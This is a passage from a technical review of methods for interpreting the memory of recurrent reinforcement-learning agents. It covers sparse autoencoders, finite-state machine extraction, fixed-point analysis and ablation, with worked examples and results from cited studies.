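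A memory can also hold more variables than it has units, which researchers call superposition. For example, a two-unit memory can store three variables along directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first variable is on, the reading along its direction is 1 and the readings along the other two are −0.5, so a cutoff at 0 identifies it. If two variables are on, each reads 0.5. If all three are on, they cancel out, and the memory looks the same as when none are on. Superposition therefore works best when only a few variables are on at a time, and *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) includes this condition in its definition.

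### Why single units still matter in a GRU

A GRU has a separate update gate for each unit, which makes single units somewhat special. If "item seen" had a unit to itself, the network could open that unit's gate when the item appeared and leave the rest of the memory unchanged. In the mixed version, an agent with health 0.8 has to move A from 0.40 to 0.80 and B from 0.40 to 0. Opening those two gates also overwrites the health part of each unit, so the candidate values have to write it back correctly. The tanh function also acts on each unit separately. Storing the sum and difference in place of A and B would therefore usually require a different update rule, even though a linear decoder could read either version equally well.

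This favours keeping variables in separate units, but it doesn't force the network to do so. The candidate depends on the whole previous memory, so the network can rebuild the health part while it adds the item part. Two variables that always change at the same moments can share a gate without any disadvantage. A memory of 128 units may also be too small for everything the agent tracks.

### The sparse autoencoder

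A sparse autoencoder looks for useful directions without labels. It is a small network, trained on recorded memory vectors while the agent stays frozen. Its encoder turns a memory vector $h$ into a longer list of feature activations $\phi$, and its decoder rebuilds the vector from them:

$$\phi = \operatorname{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,\phi + b_{\text{dec}}$$

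ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction in the memory, and the full set of columns is called the dictionary. Training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j \phi_j$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activity, so that most features are zero at any given step. The columns need a fixed length, because otherwise the network could reduce the penalty by shrinking every activation and lengthening the columns. Another design, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest activations.

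The penalty also limits which variables the method can separate. Suppose two variables lie along perpendicular directions and always switch on together, each with strength 1. The penalty is $2\lambda$ for two features but only $1.41\lambda$ for one feature pointing between them, which reconstructs the memory just as well. The autoencoder will therefore merge the two variables, even if the researcher considers them distinct.

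Health is an awkward target too, because it is almost never zero. The constant $b_{\text{dec}}$ can absorb its average, but $\phi$ can't be negative, so above-average and below-average health would probably end up as separate features. A supervised decoder is a better tool for a variable like this.

The researcher chooses the size of the dictionary, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes from the unknown number of features in the network. A dictionary that is too small merges variables, and one that is too large may split a variable into pieces or contain dead features, which never activate. Training dictionaries of several sizes can show how much the results depend on this choice. *Superposition Is Not Necessary* (2026) does this for a forecasting network, using dictionaries of half, one and four times the layer's width.

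A dictionary of 512 features for the 128-unit Doom agent has about 131,000 weights in its encoder and decoder. Twenty episodes supply at most 10,500 memory vectors, and most of these are nearly identical to their neighbours, so the researcher should record several hundred episodes before training the dictionary.

### Matching a feature to an event

A feature comes without a name. To find one, the researcher compares the steps at which the feature is active with events in the log. Suppose an item is in view for 75 of an episode's 525 steps:

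| | Item in view | No item in view | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Feature inactive | 30 | 445 | 475 |
| Total | 75 | 450 | 525 |

Precision is the share of the feature's active steps on which the event is true, here 45 / 50 = 0.90. Recall is the share of the event's steps on which the feature is active, here 45 / 75 = 0.60. The F1 score combines them as $2PR/(P+R)$, which gives 0.72.

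Precision has to be compared with how common the event is. An item is in view on 14% of steps, so a precision of 0.90 is far above chance, but it would be no better than chance for an event that is true on 90% of steps. The 45 shared steps might also all come from a single sighting.

In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) built several of these checks into a fixed rule for naming features. They wrote the list of possible names before examining any activations. A feature gets a name only if its precision and recall both reach a minimum, and it keeps the name only if both do so again in new episodes. The steps where the feature is active must also come from several episodes, with no single episode supplying too many.

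### Few studies of a carried memory

Sparse autoencoders trained on the memory a reinforcement learning agent carries between steps are still rare. In the most informative example, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained an agent by reinforcement learning to push boxes onto targets. Its memory has three LSTM layers laid out like the 10 by 10 board, with 32 hidden-state numbers for each square in each layer. Each of the 32 is called a channel and acts as a unit repeated across the board.

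They trained a TopK autoencoder on the hidden state of one square at a time and named features by inspection. Every interpretable feature they found already existed as a single channel:

| What the feature or channel indicates | F1, single channel | F1, sparse feature |
|---|---|---|
| Target square | 97.8 | 98.0 |
| Unsolved box or target | 92.8 | 90.7 |
| Solved target | 93.0 | 91.6 |
| Agent will move left | 85.1 | 76.2 |
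| Agent will move right | 91.7 | 85.8 |

For the agent's next move, the sparse features scored an average of 5.9 points lower than the channels. The feature for "left" had a precision of 96.1% but a recall of only 63.2%. This autoencoder kept just eight features per square, so it could easily have dropped a weak "left" signal.

The results fit the idea that gates encourage separate units, though one channel still had two meanings. Its positive values marked unsolved boxes and targets, and its negative values marked solved targets, much as the armour unit's colours seemed to mean different things. The autoencoder needed two features to represent these meanings. It also didn't have access to the LSTM's cell state or to neighbouring squares, so it couldn't have found a feature that combined them. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) later analysed the same agent by studying its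 channels.

More recent work on carried memories uses language models trained on text. In *WriteSAE*, Young (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the memory matrices of recurrent language models. To test a feature, he replaced what the model was about to write to its memory with the feature. In 92.4% of 4,851 cases, this changed the model's output less than writing nothing. The features therefore captured something the model used, but only 316 of the 2,048 features in the main dictionary were active on the validation data.

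DuPlessie (2026), in *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks' Effectiveness*, studied a deep Q-network, a type of reinforcement learning agent that learns the value of each action and usually has no recurrent memory. The sparse autoencoder found interpretable features, but it also had many dead features, which never activated.

### An agent that works out a hidden rule

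*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao et al., July 2026) analysed an agent that sorts nine objects into four buckets. One of two hidden rules decides which shape belongs in which bucket, and the agent's only feedback is whether each move was accepted. A good strategy is to try one rule and switch to the other after a rejection.

The agent is a transformer trained first to imitate moves generated by a program and then by reinforcement learning. At each decision, it takes the current board and up to eight earlier rounds as input, instead of carrying a memory vector from step to step. The autoencoder was trained on the 256-number vectors the agent computes during these decisions.

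One feature was active at the start of episodes, when the agent put a circle into bucket 1. These moves succeeded about half the time, as expected if the agent was testing a rule it hadn't confirmed. Another feature was active when the agent successfully put a square into bucket 2, a move that is correct only under the other rule.

For their main scores, Tan and colleagues collected every feature with a precision of at least 0.8 for a concept and counted the group as active if any member was:

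| Concepts | Recall of the group | Precision of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Four shapes | 0.785 | 0.722 |
| Four buckets | 1.000 | 0.513 |

Whenever the agent had chosen a bucket, the group of features for that bucket was active. But when a group was active, the agent had chosen that bucket only about half the time. Each feature has its own false positives, and these accumulate when many features are combined.

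Tan and colleagues also added a term to the loss that trained the features to predict the agent's action scores. This helped the bucket scores, because features for the chosen bucket are partly a product of that training. The eight concepts they scored did not include the hidden rule. The individual features suggest that the agent's state reflects which rule it is following, but the concept scores mainly measure how well the features describe the agent's next move.

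### Robot policies, events and failures

Three other studies from 2026 examine robot policies called vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Most of the experiments use OpenVLA or π0.5, which learned mainly by imitating demonstrations rather than from reward. All three studies analyze vectors from the policy's processing of the current step, not memory carried over from earlier steps, so the features they find can't show what a recurrent agent stores.

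Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, defined events from the path of the robot's gripper, without using the features. They found key moments in the path and grouped similar ones, such as approaches and releases. Then they ranked features by how closely their activity matched a brief pulse, a step up or a step down around those moments.

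Setting the top five event-ranked features to zero, one at a time, lowered OpenVLA's success rate from 68.0% to 48.8% on average. Zeroing the features with the highest average activity left the rate at 63.5%, and zeroing random ones left it at 68.7%. Only 5% of the event-ranked features were also among the most active, so sorting by activity, as DRLViz does, would have missed nearly all of them.

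In the part of π0.5 that produces movements, however, zeroing almost any top-ranked feature reduced the success rate from 96.4% to nearly zero, regardless of the ranking method. A large effect there is therefore weak evidence that a feature is tied to a particular event.

An accurate reconstruction can still disrupt an agent's behavior. In the same study, the autoencoder explained 99.9% of the variance in one layer of OpenVLA, yet the robot never succeeded when the researchers replaced the layer's vectors with their reconstructions. Small errors changed its actions, and it often stopped moving. A recurrent agent could be even more sensitive, because each reconstructed memory would also enter the next update.

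In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) linked features to the outcomes of 500 OpenVLA runs, about half of which succeeded. Sparse features predicted failure about as well as the original vectors, with AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.80. Of the 30 runs in which feature 480 was most active, 29 failed. The feature was typically active while the robot stayed almost still near the object.

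That count probably overstates the link. Rogers and colleagues scored each run by the feature's highest 40-step average. Failed runs lasted until the 520-step limit while successful ones ended earlier, so failures had more chances to reach a high value. A feature that merely recognised the task of putting both moka pots on the stove would also mark mostly failures, because the robot succeeded in only 12% of attempts. This second explanation is less likely for feature 480, because its top runs came from four tasks.

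A vision-language model then described what happened when selected features became active. On new clips, its descriptions predicted the features' activity with an average AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.58 for descriptions shuffled between features. One description scored 0.42, worse than guessing, although it sounded as specific as the others.

Ahmed and colleagues used their named features to flag failures and to explain each alarm. On π0.5 in simulation, a monitor using these features caught 99% of failures with false alarms in 3% of successful runs, while one using the full vectors caught 95% with false alarms in 6%. On the physical robot, neither monitor was clearly better than chance, partly because the operator cut failing attempts short.

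The explanations were much less accurate than the alarms. A language model turned the record of active features into a short note, for example that the policy had decided to close the gripper but never represented a grasp. These notes identified the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 failed OpenVLA episodes. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the limited list of concepts, since a simple rule applied to the same record did about as well.

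They also tested whether the names predicted the effect of forcing a feature to a high value. In OpenVLA, the robot moved in the named direction for 12 of 14 motion features. In π0.5, the robot moved the opposite way. Forcing the feature named for movement along +x reduced such movement from 36% of steps to 6%. The name correctly described when the feature was active, but it would have misled anyone who used it to steer the robot.

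### Unstable features and random baselines

Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data can find different features, which is evidence that these features are not the network's own variables. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random starting weights of a 131,000-feature autoencoder for a language model, and just 30% of the features reappeared. In Young's recurrent models, fewer than 1% of individual features had a close match in another run, although the number of features of each broad type stayed similar.

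Ahmed and colleagues found more overlap, with two runs sharing 81 to 83% of named features, but their rule had already removed the features without a consistent meaning, which are probably the least stable. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the features as a useful way to divide up the vectors, not as a complete list of what the network uses. For an agent, this suggests training several autoencoders and naming only the features that recur.

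A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct its input well without finding the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial vectors from 3,200 known features. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real networks, four autoencoder designs all explained 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. In an agent's memory, rare features, such as one for imminent death or a once-per-episode pick-up, would therefore be among the easiest to miss. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) also distinguishes between what sparse coding can recover in principle and what autoencoders recover in practice.

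Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with versions whose directions had to stay close to random starting values. On a language model, the restricted versions scored almost as well for interpretability (0.87 versus 0.90) and for identifying a concept from a single feature (0.69 versus 0.72).

Directions kept "close to random" still had considerable room to learn, because the limit was a cosine similarity of 0.8, which lets each direction turn by up to 37 degrees. When the researchers froze the directions completely, the share of variance explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58 in one design. The completely frozen version could still match the ordinary one at identifying concepts, with both scoring 0.70 at one setting. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match almost any concept by chance, as happens when someone searches through many memory units. Korznikov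 and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not as a reason to abandon them.

Stricter tests can distinguish trained networks from random ones, although *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that automatic scoring does not. Under Ahmed and colleagues' naming rule, no features qualified for names in an untrained copy of OpenVLA, and neither random directions nor OpenVLA's individual neurons qualified. In other policies, some single coordinates did qualify, mostly for movements, so the comparison should include single units too.

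Standard benchmarks are of limited help in choosing an autoencoder. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited a widely used set of tests and found that scores on two of them could get worse as an autoencoder trained. Only seven of 34 measures could reliably distinguish four similar autoencoder designs. The most reliable test apart from reconstruction error used labels from 113 datasets. A simulator can supply labels for an agent too, so it makes sense to compare autoencoders on logged events from new episodes.

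But if the log already contains the variable, a supervised decoder is usually simpler and often more accurate. *Position* (2025) argues that sparse autoencoders are most useful for discovering concepts nobody has specified in advance. A researcher studying an agent could replay the steps when an unexplained feature is most active, write down what those steps seem to share, and test that description on new episodes.

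## Dividing a long episode into memory states

Units, decoders and features each describe one aspect of the memory at a given step. To summarise an episode, a researcher also needs to know when the memory as a whole changes and whether it returns to an earlier state.

### The speed of the memory

The simplest summary is a single number per step, the memory's speed:

$$s_t = 1 - \cos(h_t, h_{t-1}) = 1 - \frac{h_t \cdot h_{t-1}}{\lVert h_t\rVert\,\lVert h_{t-1}\rVert}$$

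The speed is 0 if the two vectors point in the same direction, 1 if they are perpendicular and 2 if they are opposite. A speed curve that stays low and jumps a few times suggests that the episode consists of separate phases. Unlike a t-SNE map, the curve has no settings to choose.

*μVLA* (2026) reports such jumps in a simulated robot. In one task, the robot sees a coloured cube for five steps and then an empty table for another five. Five cubes then appear, and the robot must touch the one with the colour it saw. The robot carries a memory of 64 vectors, each with 4,096 numbers, from step to step. In the episode plotted, the speed jumped at step 5, when the coloured cube vanished, and again at step 10, when the five cubes appeared.

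The robot's policy is a version of OpenVLA fine-tuned to imitate demonstrations, not trained on reward. The demonstrations came from scripts with access to the simulator's true state, so the phases in the policy's memory may partly reflect the stages of those scripts.

Another, simpler explanation for the jumps is that the image changes abruptly at both steps. A memory that stored only the current image would jump at the same moments. In another task, the robot pushes a cube onto a target and has to return it when the target changes colour. The memory jumped when the robot switched to returning the cube, but the image changed then too. Plotting the speed of the image features on the same axis would show how much of each jump comes from the image alone.

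Some jumps are unrelated to events. In the other four tasks, the speed was already high at step 1, between 0.12 and 0.28. Every episode starts from the same learned memory, so the first update could cause a large change regardless of what the robot sees.

The researchers plotted only one successful episode per task, so the first jump might come at step 5 whether or not the cue vanishes then. They also measured success on versions of the colour task with phases of 3 to 100 steps. Plotting the speed in these versions would show whether the jumps move with the events.

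Two interventions tested whether the robot used its memory at all. Replacing the memory with random noise before every step cut success on the colour task from 94% to 9%. A robot that touched one of the five cubes at random would succeed about 20% of the time, so the noise probably disrupted the robot's movements as well as erasing the colour from its memory.

The other intervention froze the memory at its value after the first step, when the cue was in view. Success fell to 36%, which is still above chance, so the frozen memory probably carried some information about the colour. The later updates mattered, either because the robot needed several steps to store the colour or because it also used its memory to track the phase. In a task where the robot intercepted a rolling ball, success with frozen memory was only 7%, as expected when the relevant information keeps changing. These tests show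 that the robot needs its memory, but they don't show that the jumps in particular matter.

Speed can also miss important changes. Suppose 127 of the Doom agent's 128 units stay at 0.5 or −0.5, while one flag flips from −0.8 to 0.8. For vectors of equal length, the speed is half the squared change divided by the squared length:

$$s = \frac{1.6^2}{2\,(127 \times 0.25 + 0.64)} = 0.04$$

If every unit instead shifted by 0.14 without changing the vector's length, the speed would be the same. Ordinary fluctuations could therefore hide a flag that determines which item the agent looks for. The cosine also ignores changes in length. In the task of returning the cube, the average length of the robot's memory vectors rose from about 40 to about 75, but the speed reflects only changes in their direction.

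### Turning a memory into a finite-state machine

Speed can divide an episode into stretches, but a finite-state machine can also show whether two stretches are the same state, because it has a limited list of states and a table of the transitions between them. In a Moore machine, each state has one action, and the table gives the next state for every combination of state and observation.

Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, extracted such machines from trained recurrent agents. They first ran each agent and recorded its memory vectors and the image features that enter its recurrent layer. For each of the two, they trained a quantised bottleneck network, an autoencoder whose middle layer can hold only the values −1, 0 and 1:

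$$b(x) = D(\text{quantize}(E(x)))$$

The encoder $E$ compresses the vector, the quantiser rounds the result, and the decoder $D$ rebuilds the vector from the rounded values. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, which would stop the encoder from learning. The researchers therefore computed the weight updates as if the rounding step passed its input through unchanged. Just before rounding, they applied the function

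$$\phi(x) = 1.5\tanh(x) + 0.5\tanh(-3x)$$

which is flat near $x = 0$ and so makes it easier for a unit to settle on the value 0.

Next, they inserted both autoencoders into the agent, so that every memory vector and every set of image features passed through a bottleneck. Where imperfect reconstructions changed the agent's behaviour, they fine-tuned the combined network to match the original agent's action probabilities. In the game Breakout, fine-tuning raised one version's score from 32 to 423.

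Each distinct code that appears in the memory bottleneck while the new network runs becomes its own state. A bottleneck of 64 three-valued units allows about $3 \times 10^{30}$ codes, but the Pong agent used fewer than 400. A table records the transitions observed during these runs. Finally, minimisation merges states that have the same action and equivalent successors.

Here is a small machine for a shortened version of the Doom item task, in which the agent must take the green armour, then the red one. The screen flashes at each pick-up, and the episode ends after the second. The last four columns give the next state:

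| State | Situation | Action | Nothing in view | Green in view | Red in view | Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none held, nothing in view | search | A | B | C | – |
| B | none held, green in view | approach | A | B | C | D |
| C | none held, red in view | avoid | A | B | C | – |
| D | green held, nothing in view | search | D | – | E | – |
| E | green held, red in view | approach | D | – | E | – |

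A and D have the same action, but minimisation can't merge them because A leads to "avoid" and D leads to "approach" when the red armour comes into view. They differ in whether the agent remembers collecting the green armour.

On artificial tasks where Koul and colleagues knew the smallest correct machine, their method recovered it in 11 of 12 settings. They also applied it to agents with 32 GRU units that had learned six Atari games by reinforcement learning. For each game, the table gives the version with the highest score and, among ties, the smallest machine:

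| Game | Agent's score | Machine's score | States before minimising | States after | Observations after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373 | 3 | 10 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26 | 24 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 100 | 1,173 | 13 | 79 |
| Breakout | 773 | 423 | 1,898 | 8 | 30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,430 | 1,931 | 6 | 27 |

In the Pong machine, each observation leads to the same state whatever the previous state was, so Koul and colleagues concluded that the policy needs no memory. The Bowling and Freeway machines have only one observation symbol, so the screen has no effect on their actions. The Freeway agent always moves up, and the Bowling agent plays a fixed opening followed by a repeating loop of actions.

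The lower scores in Breakout and Space Invaders came from rare situations that the autoencoders reconstructed poorly. For example, after clearing the first Breakout board, the player has to press the fire button to continue. The extracted machine never pressed it, so the game timed out. A machine can therefore be accurate on most steps and still lack a state it needs to continue the game.

### What minimisation merges

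Three years later, a team including two of the same researchers criticised this last step, finding that minimisation merges states with different meanings (Danesh, Koul and colleagues, 2021, *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*). In the minimal Pong and Bowling machines, the frames that led to a single state showed quite different situations.

In the armour example, suppose the agent's memory has two versions of state D, one for a corridor and one for a dead end. If the agent searches in both and the next states are equivalent, minimisation merges them. The smaller machine takes the same actions, but it no longer shows that the memory distinguishes dead ends from corridors.

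Empty cells in the table can cause larger errors. Koul and colleagues used a minimisation method designed for incomplete tables, which can merge two states if no recorded transition distinguishes them. Suppose the agent never saw the red armour first in any recorded episode. State C would be missing, and the "red in view" cells of A and B would be empty. The method could merge A with D and B with E, leaving two states: search when nothing is in view, and approach whatever appears. This machine fits every recorded step and needs no memory, although the agent may well have remembered whether it held the green armour.

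The Pong result may have a similar cause. One unminimised Pong machine in the later study had 384 states and 369 observations, but the next state depended on the observation in only two of the states. Most of the roughly 142,000 cells in its table were therefore probably empty, and empty cells put few limits on which states minimisation can merge. Three states is also the minimum for an agent that uses three actions.

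Danesh and colleagues instead start from the full machine and simplify only its diagram. They replace each long, unbranched chain of states with one arrow labelled with the chain's length, unroll loops that always repeat the same number of times, and combine parallel arrows. This leaves the decision points, the states where the next state depends on the observation.

Differential attention is a method for finding what drives a decision. It compares two images that led to different branches and gives each pixel a share of the difference between the images' features. Functional pruning then tests whether the decision matters by removing the least used branch and sending the machine down the most common one instead. If the score stays within a set tolerance, the branch stays removed.

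In Pong, simplification left one important decision point, where the agent entered one of three loops at the start of each round. The images that led to two of the branches were almost identical. The ball's starting position differed slightly between odd and even rounds, and the agent had learned a separate routine for each. Removing all but one branch didn't change the score.

After pruning, none of the seven Atari agents had any decision points left, so each could play from a fixed sequence of actions without looking at the screen. Koul and colleagues had earlier concluded the opposite about Pong, describing a policy that needs the screen but no memory. Both descriptions can fit because the games were deterministic: if a game always unfolds in the same way, the image and the time step can each be inferred from the other. Recording the agent in varied conditions is the only way to tell whether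 it relies on the image or the time step.

Pruning gave more meaningful results in control tasks with random starting positions. When the task was balancing a pole on a cart, two decision points remained, and both depended mainly on the speed and direction of the pole's fall. In Lunar Lander, pruning removed only 11 of 195 decision points in one version, leaving a machine too large to describe briefly. In Atari games with added randomness, different episodes went through mostly different states. The same problem would probably arise with the Doom agent, because the walls and items in its environment move between episodes.

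### Extraction methods from 2025 and 2026

Another way to avoid over-merging is to compare the memory vectors themselves. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) records a network's memory after each input sequence and treats two sequences as leading to the same state once their memory vectors become indistinguishable. The corridor and the dead end would then stay separate as long as their memory vectors differ. With camera images, two vectors almost never match exactly, so the researcher must choose a tolerance, and the number of states depends on it.

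In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) extract machines for a different purpose, to guarantee how well a policy performs. They train a recurrent agent by reinforcement learning and then fit a machine to its behaviour, using either an algorithm that learns automata from examples or a second, interpretable network. The action in their machines depends on the state and the current observation, which reduces the number of states. With this design, the armour machine would need only two states, "nothing held" and "green armour held".

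If the environment's transition probabilities are known, each combination of environment state $s$ and machine state $n$ has an exact value:

$$V(s,n) = R(s,n) + \sum_{s',n'} T(s',n' \mid s,n)\,V(s',n')$$

Here $R$ is the expected reward and $T$ is the probability of moving to the next combination. A computer can solve these equations directly, whereas the value of the original recurrent agent can usually only be estimated from sample runs. However, Hudák and colleagues treat the agent as a black box, so their machine describes only what the agent does, and its states need not correspond to anything in the agent's memory.

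In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) extract machines from the memory itself. Their networks move over a grid of symbols and learn to add, multiply and simulate other programs. After training on 25 examples of binary addition with at most three digits, a network made no errors on test problems with up to 5,000 digits. The researchers proved that the extracted machines carry out the intended algorithms on inputs of any length. For the networks themselves, the proofs rely on additional assumptions, which the researchers checked by experiment.

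These networks imitated an expert's actions instead of learning from reward, and they read one symbol at a time from a small alphabet, which makes extraction much easier than for an agent that receives images. Still, the result shows that a trained recurrent memory can implement an exact finite-state machine, and that researchers can sometimes recover it.

### Fixed points and slow directions

Some memories don't divide naturally into states. Health can take any value from 0 to 100, and a finite-state machine would have to cut it into arbitrary steps. A more suitable approach treats the memory as a dynamical system and asks where it would settle if the observation stopped changing. A fixed point is a memory vector that the update leaves unchanged:

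$$f(h^*, o) = h^*$$

The half-open unit from the first section, $w_t = \tfrac12 w_{t-1} + \tfrac12\tanh(2w_{t-1})$, has three fixed points, at about −0.96, 0 and 0.96. Near a fixed point, each update multiplies a small deviation by a constant factor. At ±0.96 the factor is 0.58, so a deviation of 0.05 shrinks to 0.03 in one step, and the unit corrects small errors in the value it holds. At 0 the factor is 1.5, so any deviation grows until the unit reaches one of the outer points.

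A memory with many units has a separate factor for each of several directions, called the eigenvalues of the update's Jacobian, the matrix of its slopes. The number of steps over which a deviation shrinks to 37% of its size is

$$\tau = \frac{1}{\left|\ln|\lambda|\right|}$$

If a change to the memory along some direction is multiplied by 0.58 at each step, it fades over about 2 steps. With a factor of 0.99, it fades over about 100. A direction with a factor near 1 is called a slow direction. It can hold a graded quantity, such as an estimate of health, because the memory drifts back only slowly after an event pushes it.

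To test whether the Doom agent can retain its item count, a researcher could take the memory vectors recorded after zero, one, two and three pick-ups and update each for several hundred steps, using the same image of a bare wall as input. If the vectors settled at four different points, the agent could hold the count without further reminders. If they all moved to the same point, the agent would be losing the count, at least while it sees only a wall.

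### Agents that follow an odour

Singh, van Breugel and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent behaviour and neural dynamics in artificial agents tracking odour plumes*, tried this approach on reinforcement learning agents that search for the source of an odour in changing wind, as flying insects do. At each step, an agent received the odour concentration and the wind's speed and direction relative to its body, and it chose how far to turn and move. Its memory had 64 units and no gates. An episode lasted up to 300 steps, or 12 seconds. The researchers trained 14 agents and analysed the best five.

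In Singh and colleagues' agents, the first five to eight principal components explained 90% of the variance in the memory. Random drift also produces low dimensionality within a single long episode. If many units follow independent random walks, principal component $k$ explains about $6/(\pi^2k^2)$ of the variance, so the first six together explain about 91%. Drift is a less likely explanation for these agents because the analysis combined several wind conditions. Variance doesn't measure usefulness, however, so the remaining 10% could include useful information, such as a small flag.

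The researchers divided behaviour into three modes. An agent was tracking when it met odour at least every half second, recovering when the gap was somewhat longer, and lost after more than about a second without odour. They chose the thresholds by eye. In four of the five agents, the memory traced a rough loop while the agent was lost and a funnel shape while it was tracking. While the agent was recovering, the memory occupied a less regular region between the two.

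The memory also contained the time since the last contact with odour, which the researchers had used to define the modes. We would therefore expect some separation between the modes even if the memory contained only a gradually changing record of that time, so the different shapes are more informative than the separation.

Most timescales $\tau$ were within 12 steps, or half a second, but the longest in each agent ranged from 57 to 117 steps. These longer timescales seem to matter, because agents that had no recurrent memory and instead received up to 12 steps of past observations did worse in every wind condition, especially when the wind changed direction. The researchers calculated the timescales with all inputs set to zero (no odour and no apparent wind). Since the simulated wind never stopped, this situation is probably unusual, and the timescales during normal flight could be different.

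They found no fixed points and concluded that existing methods based on fixed points don't apply to the continuous, irregular structures in these agents' memories.

### When the observation keeps changing

A fixed point belongs to one particular observation. When the observation changes, the fixed point usually moves, and the memory may never reach it. Consider a single unit that averages its input:

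$$h_t = 0.9\,h_{t-1} + 0.1\,o_t$$

If the observation stays at 1, the unit settles at 1. If the observation swings smoothly between −1 and 1, completing a cycle every 20 steps, the unit swings between about −0.32 and 0.32 and lags by about three and a half steps. It never settles, although it has a stable fixed point for every observation. Plotting two such units with different decay rates against each other would show a closed loop, which someone could mistake for a rhythm the agent generates internally.

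The memory loop in agents that have lost the odour may come from the agent and its environment together. A lost agent flies in spirals or swings from side to side, so the wind direction relative to its body also rotates or swings. That input could drive the memory around a loop, while the memory in turn keeps the agent turning. Feeding the network a constant observation would show whether the memory continues to cycle by itself.

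In *Modulation of temporal decision-making in a deep reinforcement learning agent*, Pednekar, Khaluf and colleagues (2025) had a similar difficulty when they looked for a timer in their agent. The agent learned to put an onion in an oven, wait until the soup was ready and deliver it. Cooking took a fixed number of steps, from 7 to 10 depending on the version, and nothing in the observation indicated when it had finished.

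The principal components of the LSTM's hidden state oscillated and reset after each delivery, but the researchers found no clear sign of a timer. Some oscillations matched the cooking time, but the agent repeated much the same trip for every soup, so its observations followed a similar cycle. The researchers also did not analyze the cell state, which could store a count.

The agent may not have needed a timer, since a version without an LSTM solved the same task by repeatedly trying the oven until the soup was ready. Pednekar and colleagues contrast their result with a 2019 agent that was trained specifically to reproduce time intervals and showed counter-like activity. They suggest that their own agent lacked a clear timer because it received no immediate reward for accurate timing.

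This task would suit an analysis that holds the observation constant. If the agent stands still while the soup cooks, its observation doesn't change, so holding it constant doesn't give the network unfamiliar input. Any change in the memory must then come from the network itself. A researcher could record how the memory changes while the soup cooks and check whether the agent reaches for the oven when the memory arrives at a particular point.

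## Changing the memory to find out what the agent uses

A decoder can show that an agent's memory contains the number of items it has collected. To find out whether the agent uses that number, a researcher has to change it and see whether the agent behaves differently.

### A unit's direct effect on the next action

The cheapest check needs no new episodes. It multiplies a unit's value by its outgoing weights, as in the earlier example of the Doom agent's action scores. To see what favours left over right, a researcher can use the difference between the two weights, after subtracting the unit's average value $\bar h_i$:

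$$c_{t,i} = (h_{t,i} - \bar h_i)\,(W_{\text{left},i} - W_{\text{right},i})$$

Without the subtraction, a unit that stays at 0.9 and has weights of 2 and 0 would add 1.8 to left's lead at every step, whatever the agent had seen.

An agent can use a memory unit whose direct contribution to its actions is zero. Suppose unit F stores the cue in a T-maze but has no outgoing weights to the actions. When the junction comes into view at step 50, the memory update combines F with the new image and writes the result to unit G, which favours one turn. If the researcher erases F at step 10, the action probabilities stay the same for 40 steps, and then the agent turns the wrong way. Because F's direct contribution is zero throughout, the researcher can detect its role only by changing it and running the network forward to the junction.

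The calculation also requires a linear path from memory to actions. In the Sokoban agent that Taufeeque and colleagues trained, a layer of 256 hidden units lies between the two, so one unit's effect on an action depends on the values of other units.

### What to put in place of the old value

Ablation overwrites a unit's value to remove its information, but the replacement value can cause problems. If a unit normally stays between 0.6 and 0.9, the rest of the network has never received a zero from it. Zero can also have a meaning. The Doom armour unit seemed to stay near zero until the agent had seen any armour, so zero may mean that it has seen none. Using the mean instead is no safer for a flag that spends half its time at −0.8 and half at 0.8, because its mean is 0, halfway between "no" and "yes".

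A value from another episode keeps the unit within its normal range, but it may not fit the other units. Take the earlier example in which A + B gives the agent's health and (A − B) / 0.8 indicates whether it has seen an item. An agent with health 0.2 that has seen the item has A = 0.50 and B = −0.30. In another episode, an agent with health 0.8 that has also seen it has A = 0.80. Copying only A into the first agent gives a health of 0.5 and an "item seen" value of

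$$\frac{0.80 - (-0.30)}{0.8} = 1.375$$

which should never be above 1. Both agents had seen the item, yet the copy changed that variable anyway.

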